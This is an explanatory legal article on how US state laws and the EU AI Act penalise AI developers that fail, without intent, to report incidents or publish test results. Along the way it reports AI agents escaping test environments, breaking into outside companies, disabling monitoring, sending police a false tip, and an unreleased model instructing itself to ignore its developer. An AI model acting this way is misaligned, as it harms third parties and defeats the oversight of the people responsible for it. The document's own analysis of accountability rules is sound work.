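# Penalties for AI developers that fail to disclose incidents or test results without intending to

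## What counts as failing to disclose without intent?

Companies that develop advanced AI increasingly have a legal duty to report serious incidents involving their systems and to publish the results of their risk tests. A company can fail in that duty without meaning to hide anything, because its staff overlooked something, misjudged it or kept poor records. How to respond to such failures became a practical question in 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each acknowledged that their AI agents (programs that use an AI model to carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Reuters reported in November that developers often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months later, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

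The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) gives dates for several of these cases. Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May, and Google confirmed it on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian health-statistics portal on 18 June. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made that public on 24 September and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. Anthropic disclosed on 9 October that one of its models had, on 18 July, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, also reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

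The security company Manifold Security logged 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 and found a median of 70 days between the AI agent's first harmful action and disclosure by the company involved, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026). Because the count starts with the agent's action, it includes the time the company took to notice the incident as well as the time it took to report it.

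A gap between two dates does not show whether a company waited on purpose, did not know, or decided that it had nothing to report. It also does not prove that anyone broke a law. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover these events.

### What developers have to disclose

A disclosure duty is a legal duty to report or publish information without waiting for someone to ask for it. *California SB 53* (2025), a state law on the most capable ("frontier") AI models, contains two such duties. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, large developers must publish a safety framework and transparency reports, and developers must report "critical safety incidents", a narrow class of grave events, to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act, which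 takes effect on 1 January 2027, also treats transparency and incident reporting as separate duties, in separate sections.

Researchers use "incident" more broadly than these statutes do. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) count events that harmed people, property or the environment, as well as near misses that could have done so.

Somebody has to notice an incident before anybody can report it, so "we did not know" can fully explain a missing incident report. That explanation is weak for a missing evaluation result, the outcome of a test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards work, because the result exists only if the company or a contractor ran the test. Someone therefore had the result, and its absence from the published document still needs explaining.

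The 2026 cases blur this distinction, since many of them happened during tests. Anthropic found three break-ins only after it had reviewed the records of more than 141,000 evaluation runs, according to the Associated Press. An outside firm, Irregular, had run the tests in which the break-ins happened. A developer can have access to a record without having read it, and a developer whose models go through hundreds of thousands of tests will always have far more records than its staff have read.

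### The ladder of fault

Fault means blameworthiness for a failure, and lawyers grade it by what the people responsible wanted, knew or should have known. The best-known American scale comes from the Model Penal Code of 1962, a model criminal statute, which has four grades: purpose (here "intent"), knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Conduct without any fault ranks below all four. In each of the table's invented examples, a developer's AI agent breaks into another company's server during a test, and the developer doesn't report it by the legal deadline.

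| Rung | State of mind of those responsible | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | They want the authority not to find out | An executive tells staff to hold the report back until a new model has launched |
| Knowledge | They know they will miss the duty, though missing it is not their aim | A compliance manager knows the report is due on Friday and lets the day pass because the team is busy |
| Recklessness | They are aware of a serious risk of missing it and run that risk without good reason | Engineers warn that nobody reads the alerts from test runs, and management carries on testing |
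| Negligence | They are unaware of the risk, but a reasonable company would have seen it | The alerts go to the mailbox of an employee who left in the spring, and nobody has checked |
| No fault | They took reasonable care and missed it all the same | The agent uses a flaw that no one had known of and leaves no trace in logs that staff review daily |

Under strict liability, a company is liable for a missed report even if it was not at fault, though its state of mind may still affect how much it pays.

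Bad faith, meaning deliberate concealment or a dishonest purpose, is the highest level of fault. Knowledge is harder to classify, because the manager who knowingly lets Friday's deadline pass conceals nothing, yet few people would call that failure unintended. The three lowest levels are clearer cases of failing without intent, because nobody responsible for reporting knew that the company was missing a duty.

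Much of the disagreement over unintended failures is about a common case that does not fit the ladder neatly. A company's lawyers discuss an event properly but wrongly conclude that the law does not require a report. The company then chose not to report but did not mean to break the law. Someone who cares about honesty will want to put this near the bottom of the ladder. Someone who worries about incentives will point out that a company can nearly always read a vague threshold in a way that does not require it to report, and that a mistake about the law is traditionally no excuse.

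Outsiders seldom have the evidence to say which level of fault a real event involved. When California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, chiefly over its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, the attorney general's office alleged that the company had "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Ignoring a sign requires having seen it, which suggests recklessness or something worse, while missing one is negligence at most. The allegation allows for either, and no court has tested it.

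### How disclosure fails without bad faith

Before an incident reaches a regulator or the public, someone has to notice it, tell the right colleague, judge it serious enough to report, and write it up fully and on time. Any of these steps can fail by accident or on purpose, so knowing which step failed does not show how much the developer is at fault.

A company may fail to disclose an incident because it never detected it. How much it is to blame depends on how hard its staff were looking. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list compiled by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, no agent took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence in its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch every listed case if companies applied it, so bad luck would be a poor excuse for missing one of them. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*,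 OpenAI admitted after the Hugging Face attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. If the researchers had said so beforehand, and managers had understood the risk, the gap would look more like recklessness than negligence. Monitoring is also getting harder. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. California's attorney general noted this in the lawsuit, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A developer that misses an incident because the agent disabled its monitoring can fairly claim to be without fault, at least the first time.

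Sometimes a member of staff does notice a problem, but the information goes no further. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team had seen early signs of the trouble in late May, but that their significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July. If a company is treated as knowing whatever one of its teams knows, the time it has to report can start weeks earlier.

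In other cases the people responsible for reporting know about the event but judge it to be below the reporting threshold. Irregular, which also ran the tests in which Gemini broke into three companies, alerted Google in late July. ANI's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* reports that Google thought the event did not warrant disclosure, since the model had done no damage and had stopped once it recognised its mistake. Industry observers disagreed. Google did not tell the public, but said it had informed the three companies and federal authorities. The break-ins still count as incidents under Wei and Heim's definition, because entering a stranger's network with a guessed password could have caused harm.

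OpenAI made a similar judgement about a dormant German software wiki where its agents had been leaving messages. Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there and published their findings in September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI officials already knew of the episode and had chosen not to disclose it, according to a Reuters story carried as NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. The company said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had reported before. The 2026 pattern of outsiders publishing incidents first therefore does not show that developers were unaware of them. Within days volunteers had found more sites where agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), but such finds cannot by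 themselves show whether a developer missed something or chose to stay silent.

Reports can also come late because nobody had set a deadline. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI describing its earlier disclosures as "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". The company had often held cases until it could report several together or include them in the document accompanying a new model. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary procedure for cases in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Fried and Sabin (2026) explain in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee may flag a case, which safety staff then sort. Cases that are ready go public within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, generally ones involving other organisations,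 take longer.

OpenAI allows itself further delay for security and legal reasons and for "responsible disclosure", the practice of giving the maker of faulty software time to repair it before anyone publishes the fault. Some of this delay is in the public interest, since describing an open security hole helps attackers. But that is a much better reason to delay publishing details than to avoid telling a regulator, who can receive a report in confidence.

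A company that reports an incident before its investigation ends will often get something wrong. Both OpenAI and Anthropic later admitted that incidents had gone further than they first reported, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. Penalizing every incomplete first report would teach companies to wait. How much is missing also depends on what the rule requires. Manifold found that only 24% of the incidents in its log had a full account of the root cause, and 12% had the exact model and version, as IT Brew reports. New York's reporting form will cover four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance. A developer could complete the form and still leave out most of what Manifold was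 looking for.

Developers can unintentionally fail to disclose test results by leaving them out of the safety document published with a new model. This document, usually called a system card, describes the tests the company ran and what they showed. For example, a team might test a model for dangerous biological knowledge and finish the card, and then a second run with better prompts might produce a much higher score that nobody adds. The card would then be misleading, even though everyone who worked on it was honest. Tying disclosure to system cards can also miss unreleased models, which may never get a card. One of the six cases that OpenAI published in September concerned an unreleased model that had written itself instructions to ignore its developer's messages.

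### Penalty, compensation and correction

People who say that a company "should pay" for a failure may mean different things, such as a civil penalty, compensation or a corrective order. A civil penalty is money that a company pays to the state for breaking a rule, without a criminal conviction, and is meant to punish and deter. Compensation goes to the people who suffered a loss, and its size depends on that loss. A corrective order sets out what the company must do from now on. A settlement from outside AI included all three. In June 2026, the mortgage company Select Portfolio Servicing agreed to pay $1.6 million in civil penalties and $3 million in relief to consumers, and to change how it treats homeowners, according to the California Attorney General's *Consumer Protection* (2026).

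In the table's example of a developer whose alerts went to an abandoned mailbox, a regulator can order the developer to file the missing report and repair its alert system without first deciding who was to blame. The company whose server the agent entered may deserve compensation if an earlier warning would have let it change its passwords in time. Often nobody will have such a loss, because a late report to an authority mainly deprives the public of knowledge, and no single person can claim damages for that. In those cases, a penalty may be the state's only way to make the developer bear a cost. The developer's good faith matters more for a penalty than for the other remedies.

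Press reports differ on the remedies California seeks in its suit against OpenAI. The Associated Press reports that the state wants a court to order changes and make the company give up profits from risky practices. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* mentions financial penalties, and NPR mentions monetary damages. Giving up profits is a separate remedy that takes away what a company gained, whether or not anyone else lost by it. For an unintended failure to report, that sum could be close to zero, because a developer unaware of the failure had no plan to profit from it.

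## Do American AI laws require fault before they penalise silence?

For a missing report or test result, they do not. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law under which a large frontier developer can owe a civil penalty for failing to report an incident or publish a required document, and in none of them does the state have to prove intent, recklessness or even negligence. The same laws do excuse a false statement if the company made it honestly and reasonably. (A large frontier developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and has yearly revenue above $500 million, counting its affiliates.)

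Only California's law, SB 53, which took effect at the start of the year, is in force in December 2026. New York's RAISE Act and most of the Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers in both states borrowed heavily from California, so the three texts match almost word for word on the points that matter most here.

### What developers must report and publish

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and New York and Illinois use the same list:

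- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result. (Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output.)
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to bring it out does not count.

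A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision, or by evading control.

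These thresholds are high. If a thief copied a model's weights or an agent broke into a dozen companies, only the deception category could require a report unless somebody was hurt or the damage passed $1 billion. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the incidents that leading developers had disclosed by November had caused neither widespread deaths nor damage on that scale. An honest failure to report is therefore most likely in the deception category. A death is hard to overlook, but staff can know exactly what a model did and still disagree about whether it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

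A separate duty covers test results. A large frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments the company carried out under its frontier AI framework (the document setting out how it assesses and manages such risks), the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card containing this information is enough. For models used inside the company, the developer sends the state a confidential summary of any risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

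In the earlier example, a system card omits a second, much higher score on a biology test. If the company ran the second test before release and as part of its framework, the card probably lacks a required result, in which case the company has broken the law even if its staff made an honest mistake. If it ran the test a week after release, this duty does not require it to publish the score until it releases another model or a substantially changed version.

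California gives developers 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, starting no later than when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. A developer that learns more after its first report may file an amended one.

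| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Mostly from 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
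| Yearly outside audit | No | Proposed | From 2028 |

### A false statement has an excuse, a missing report has none

SB 53 penalises a large frontier developer that fails to publish or send the state a compliant document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own framework, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its framework. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the penalty.

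The ban on false statements exempts any statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must hold. An executive who sincerely tells the public that a model cannot help build a weapon, without having looked at the test results, has acted in good faith but not reasonably. The minimum fault required for liability for a false statement is therefore negligence.

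The exception applies only to the subdivision on statements. The duties to publish and to report are elsewhere in the act and have no such exception. Courts usually presume that lawmakers who put a condition in one provision and leave it out of another did so on purpose. Courts often read a mental element into criminal statutes that lack one, but they are much less willing to do so when the only sanction is a civil penalty. On its face, SB 53 therefore imposes strict liability for a missing report or document.

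The duty to report incidents depends partly on knowledge, because the 15 days start only when the developer learns of an incident. A company that never detects an incident does not breach that duty, but it may still break the law in another way. Its framework must describe how it identifies critical safety incidents. If the company promised in the framework to review its logs every day and did not, it has failed to comply with the framework, and again there is no good-faith excuse. The duty to publish test results has no knowledge requirement, and its deadline is the release date, which the company chooses.

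The two rules overlap because an omission can make an otherwise accurate document misleading. If the attorney general sued over the incomplete system card as a misleading statement, the company could argue that it wrote the card in good faith after reasonable checks. That defence would fail if the attorney general sued over the same card as a non-compliant document. The good-faith exception would still protect interviews, blog posts and other voluntary statements, as well as claims in a complete report that turn out to be wrong.

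The law has decent reasons to treat false statements more gently than omissions. A claim about catastrophic risk is often a forecast, and a company that risked $1 million whenever a forecast failed would publish as few as it could. An official can easily check whether a report arrived by day 15, and an excuse for honest oversight would be easy to claim and hard to disprove. This reasoning is weaker for the deception category, where the decision whether to report depends on a judgement about risk. A developer that reasonably but wrongly believes an event falls below the threshold, and writes to the state to explain why, has an excuse for the false statement in its letter but can still be penalised for not filing the report.

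A developer may deliberately redact a published document where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. A company that forgets to include a result is not in compliance, even if it could lawfully have redacted that result.

The penalty clause also applies only to large frontier developers, although every developer of a frontier model has to report critical safety incidents. A developer with revenue of $400 million that deliberately hides an incident owes nothing under this clause, while a larger one that knows of the same incident and forgets to report it can owe up to $1 million. SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws, so the state might still be able to act against the smaller company under those laws.

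### How California removed fault from its penalties

SB 53 graded penalties by fault until late in its passage. In early July 2025, the bill had a higher maximum penalty, with the amount still blank, for "willful or reckless" violations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), for a hearing on 16 July, replaced this with tiers based on both what the company knew and how much danger it created. The table compares these tiers with the current law. "Danger" here means a material risk of death, serious physical injury or catastrophe.

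| Violation | Maximum under the July tiers | Maximum as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, no danger | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Unknowing, with danger | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, no danger | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, with danger, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing, with danger, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

The committee gave late publication of a required report as an example of the lowest tier. A developer that made this mistake for the first time would have owed nothing if it published the report within 30 days of hearing from the attorney general.

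In September lawmakers replaced the tiers with a single maximum of $1 million and a penalty that depends on "the severity of the violation". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its second analysis of the bill, for a hearing on 11 September, listed this change among the concessions to opponents and described it as a cut in the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. The maximum did fall for repeated, knowing and dangerous violations, but for an unintended failure that endangered nobody it rose a hundredfold, and developers lost the right to correct the mistake.

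The second analysis reproduces a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet objected to a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error". They asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation, and for more flexibility on incident reports while a company was still investigating. The bill became law without either change, except that companies can amend a report. The letter overstated the fine, since $1 million is the maximum, although the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, described it the same way at a hearing, according to CalMatters. The letter is still good evidence that legislators knew the clause could penalise honest mistakes and left it that way.

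The final law makes less allowance for honest failures than the July draft did, but other changes in the same period helped developers. Lawmakers added the good-faith exception for statements and narrowed the definition of an incident, so the law covers fewer failures. Under the July text, theft of a model's weights was reportable even if nobody was hurt, a loss of control was reportable even if it damaged only property, and a model's deception was reportable even if it showed no increase in catastrophic risk. The committee's July amendments would also have treated a model's first crossing of one of the developer's own danger thresholds as a critical safety incident, so a test result alone could have started the 15-day limit. As enacted, the law requires such a result only in the summaries that accompany a release or go to the state each quarter.

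### Does "severity" leave room for fault?

Even if fault does not affect whether a company is liable, it might still affect how much the company pays. Neither SB 53 nor the other two laws define "severity". Suppose two developers each file the same report 40 days late, one because an employee forgot and the other because an executive wanted to launch a product first. They owe the same if severity means only consequences, such as how long the state went without the information and how dangerous that was, but the second owes more if severity includes fault.

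The drafting history is the best argument for counting only consequences. Legislators removed a distinction between knowing and unknowing violations from the draft text. The good-faith exception shows that they could write a test of honesty where they wanted one. Another section of the same California code, on penalties for unfair competition, lists the seriousness of misconduct and its wilfulness as separate factors, which suggests that seriousness does not automatically include wilfulness. SB 53 also directs courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes. One of these is to get timely information to public authorities, and a 40-day delay in reporting a dangerous model leaves an authority equally uninformed whether the company forgot or lied.

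But the penalty depends on the severity of the *violation*, not of the harm or the incident, and most people would call a deliberate violation more severe than an accidental one. The committee's second analysis described penalties under the old tiers, which were based on both knowledge and danger, as having "scaled with the violation". It described the new rule in similar terms, without indicating that knowledge no longer mattered. Lawmakers may have meant "severity" to cover both factors. If only consequences counted, a company that deliberately hid information that turned out to be harmless would pay as little as one that had lost the file, which would be odd.

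The broader meaning fits the word better and would let a court consider fault, but no court has yet had to choose between the two. Under either meaning, fault cannot raise a penalty above the maximum. There is no minimum, so a judge who found a developer blameless could still hold it liable and set a token penalty. Fault is likely to matter earlier, when an attorney general decides whether to sue over an honest mistake.

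New York's law contains a further, weak hint in its section on violations, which preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone or something else was responsible for harm from an incident. That argument would be most useful in a penalty case if the size of the penalty depended on harm. It would do little to show that a company's failure to report was innocent.

### New York and Illinois

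New York also cut its maximum penalties. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat, according to the California committee's second analysis. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating changes with lawmakers, then signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The final text, bill S8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat, again depending on severity.

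A higher maximum penalty for later violations indirectly takes account of fault, since a company that has already been penalised can hardly claim not to know its duties. But it is a rough substitute for a fault requirement, because the maximum rises after any earlier violation, even an innocent one. The maximum penalty for a second honest oversight is therefore three times that for a first deliberate concealment.

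New York also has a smaller, daily penalty. Large frontier developers must file a statement of who owns them and whom the state can contact. If a developer fails to file it, or does not correct false information in it, a new office in the Department of Financial Services may, after notice and a hearing, charge $1,000 a day. A company that forgot to file for a year could owe $365,000. This penalty has no good-faith exception, even for false information, perhaps because a company can be expected to know these details about itself.

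Illinois goes furthest, making failure to have an audit a violation. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first American state AI law to require independent audits, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor. The Act uses New York's two maximums, California's language on severity and the same exception for honest and reasonable statements. It also includes the $1,000 daily charge for a missing ownership statement.

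The Illinois law requires developers to provide their summaries of test results in a machine-readable format. A company that published every result but unintentionally used a format that software could not read would have failed to publish a compliant document, and it would avoid a large penalty only if the violation were judged to be of low severity. The law also requires yearly auditors to describe any material departure from the rules on frameworks and published reports, and to explain the reasons for it. Those explanations will sometimes help the attorney general determine whether an omission was careless or deliberate. The audit does not directly cover the separate section on incident reports.

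A New York bill would add a similar check. The New York State Assembly (2026) sent it to its science and technology committee on 29 July. Large developers would have to hire an outside verifier each year to assess whether they followed their frameworks, whether their redactions were proper and whether their statements to the public and the state were consistent with the verifier's findings. Failing to hire one would be a new ground for the existing penalty. The bill restates the penalty clause in full but neither defines severity nor adds an excuse for honest omissions. Verifiers would probably uncover more of those omissions, so the lack of an excuse would matter more than it does now.

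### Federal proposals

No federal AI law penalises a developer for silence. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Congress had not passed any such law on AI by mid-October 2026, and says the Trump administration's policy relies mainly on executive orders and voluntary industry pledges. A company that breaks a pledge to share test results may be embarrassed or face a claim that it misled its customers, but the pledge itself carries no civil penalty.

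Congress has several competing proposals before it, some of which would displace the state laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), which calls the draft the Great American AI Act, reports that it would also require twice-yearly audits of the leading developers. Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026) says that a rival House bill, H.R. 9925 or the FRONTIER Act, could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI.

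Anthropic has circulated its own draft. According to Baker Botts, it would require developers to test their models, publish reports on new ones and report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce, and it would override some state laws on the same subjects. Baker Botts and CNA both describe a court order stopping the release or use of a model that poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, but neither mentions a fine for a missing report. Such an order could stop a dangerous model, but it would not penalise a company for reporting a past incident three months late. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

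The law is unlikely to settle quickly. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring finds support in both parties for rules on frontier models but expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

States could still penalise breaches of federal standards. All three state laws let officials designate a federal law, or even a federal guidance document, as a substitute for the state's own incident-reporting rules if it is at least roughly as strict. A developer that chooses the federal standard and then fails to meet it violates the state act. This works only while the state acts remain in force, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. If Congress overrode the state reporting rules without setting its own penalty, a large developer that failed to report an incident would risk less than it does in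 California now, whether it had forgotten the incident or hidden it.

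## Does European law fine a developer that did not mean to withhold?

European law can fine a developer that did not mean to withhold information if the developer was careless. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation covering companies that place AI on the EU market, lets the European Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model for failing to report a serious incident, but only if the Commission finds that the developer acted "intentionally or negligently". A developer that took reasonable care and still failed to report owes nothing under the Act, but could owe up to $1 million under California's SB 53. A careless developer faces a far higher maximum in Europe, €300 million if its yearly turnover is €10 billion.

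Separate rules cover "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. For these systems, the Act lists intent and negligence only as factors an authority considers, so it is less clear whether a company that was not at fault can be fined.

### Two duties to report

Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the Act as requiring providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Act does not set a number of days.

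Article 73 sets time limits for reporting incidents involving high-risk systems, which start when the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes "aware" of the incident. The European Commission's official online text, *Article 73*, also allows an incomplete first report if a complete one follows, so a company that files on time with gaps in its account has not failed to report.

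| | General-purpose models with systemic risk | High-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Article 55 | Article 73 |
| Recipient | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | National authorities, or the AI Office for systems it supervises |
| Time limit | "Without undue delay" | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
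| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Depends on the provision breached and on national law |
| Role of fault | Condition of any fine | Factor in whether to fine and how much |

A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has no threshold for property damage like California's $1 billion one. However, it is unclear whether the definition covers break-ins that injure nobody and destroy little. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that OpenAI had to report its agents'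 attack on Hugging Face but that future incidents may fall outside the reporting duty.

### Fault as a condition and fault as a factor

Under Article 101, which governs fines for general-purpose models, the Commission can fine a developer that negligently fails to report, even if it did not mean to withhold anything. For example, it could fine a developer whose report went missing because nobody had been given the job of sending it. It could not fine a developer with a well-tested reporting procedure if the filing software failed without warning and a finished report never reached the authority, because nobody was negligent.

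Once the Commission has established negligence, the size of the fine depends on the "nature, gravity and duration" of the breach and on proportionality, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. Fault can therefore affect both whether a developer is fined and how much, since a deliberate breach is arguably graver than a careless one.

Article 99, which covers fines for high-risk systems, does not require an infringement to be intentional or negligent. Authorities must consider its "intentional or negligent character" both when they decide whether to fine and when they set the amount. *CHAPTER XII*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the penalty rules as first adopted, lists several other factors that could help a company that failed by accident, including the safeguards it had in place, how far it cooperated, and whether the company itself told the authority about the breach.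 A company whose filing system failed would have good arguments on all three, but the wording doesn't guarantee that it would avoid a fine.

In practice, the difference mostly affects what the authority must prove. If negligence is a condition for a fine, the authority has to show what a careful company would have done and how this one fell short. If negligence is only a factor, the authority could fine the company because of the missing report alone and leave the company to argue for leniency.

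Article 99 sets an EU-wide maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaches of certain listed provisions. Article 73, which requires incident reports, is not on the list, so each country has to set its own penalty for failing to file one. A provider with no reporting procedure could still face the EU-wide maximum, because Article 16, which is on the list, requires a quality management system that includes such a procedure. The maximum therefore applies more clearly to a company that never wrote a procedure than to one that had a procedure and deliberately ignored it.

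Article 101 also allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information, again only if the company was at least negligent. If the Commission asked a developer to disclose every escape from a test environment, it could fine the developer for carelessly leaving one out, even if that escape was too minor to require a report otherwise.

### What the Code of Practice adds

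The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025, puts numbers on "without undue delay". Companies that sign its safety and security chapter promise to send the AI Office a first report within these limits, counted from when they learn that their model was involved:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights
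- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations

They also promise updates at least every four weeks while the incident remains unresolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

The five-day limit matters most for the 2026 incidents, because the Act's own definition has no separate category for cyberattacks. Signatories also commit to checking outside sources, such as press reports and research papers, for incidents. A signatory that missed an incident described in the newspapers would struggle to show it had taken care.

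Under the Code, signatories disclose test results mainly to the regulator. They give the AI Office a report on each model's risks and evaluations, normally by the time they release the model, and publish a summary only where necessary. The Act also requires providers to keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, up to date and to hand it over on request. In the earlier example, the developer whose system card left out a second, higher biology score might therefore have broken no duty to publish. But if the score was also missing from its documentation, the Commission could ask whether that was negligent.

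Missing a deadline under the Code is good evidence of a breach of the Act, though not automatically a breach, because a company that accepted five days as reasonable can hardly argue that a five-week delay was not undue. Article 101 requires the Commission to take Code commitments into account when it sets a fine, but doesn't specify whether they should raise or lower it. The Commission promised that during the Code's first year it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, but that allowance ended when its power to fine began.

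*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code, X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta has the same legal duty to report as the others if it provides a model with systemic risk, but it has not accepted the Code's deadlines.

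### What the 2026 amendments postponed

The duty on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026. In July 2026, a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed most of the Act's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports.

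It is less clear whether the start date of Article 73 moved too. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, an unofficial edition, still gives 2 August 2026. The date matters little in practice, because a duty to report incidents in high-risk systems covers almost nothing until the rules defining those systems take effect.

The same amendments gave the AI Office direct supervision of two groups of AI systems: those built by the company that made the underlying model, and those that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. For these systems, the new Article 75c closes the gap in Article 99 by allowing fines for breaches of any applicable provision, "including those not listed in Article 99(4)". It adds no requirement of intent or negligence and instead uses Article 99's list of factors. The AI Office would therefore have to prove negligence to fine a company for a missing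 report about its model, but perhaps not for a missing report about a high-risk system the company built on that model.

A company that forgets to file a report may still face a fine more than five years later. Under Article 75c, the AI Office has five years to impose a fine, but if a breach continues, the five years start only when it ends. If courts treat an unfiled report as a continuing breach, the period would not begin until the company filed. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a Commission draft published in October would also let certain investigative steps restart the five years, up to a limit of ten.

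### Has the Commission fined anyone?

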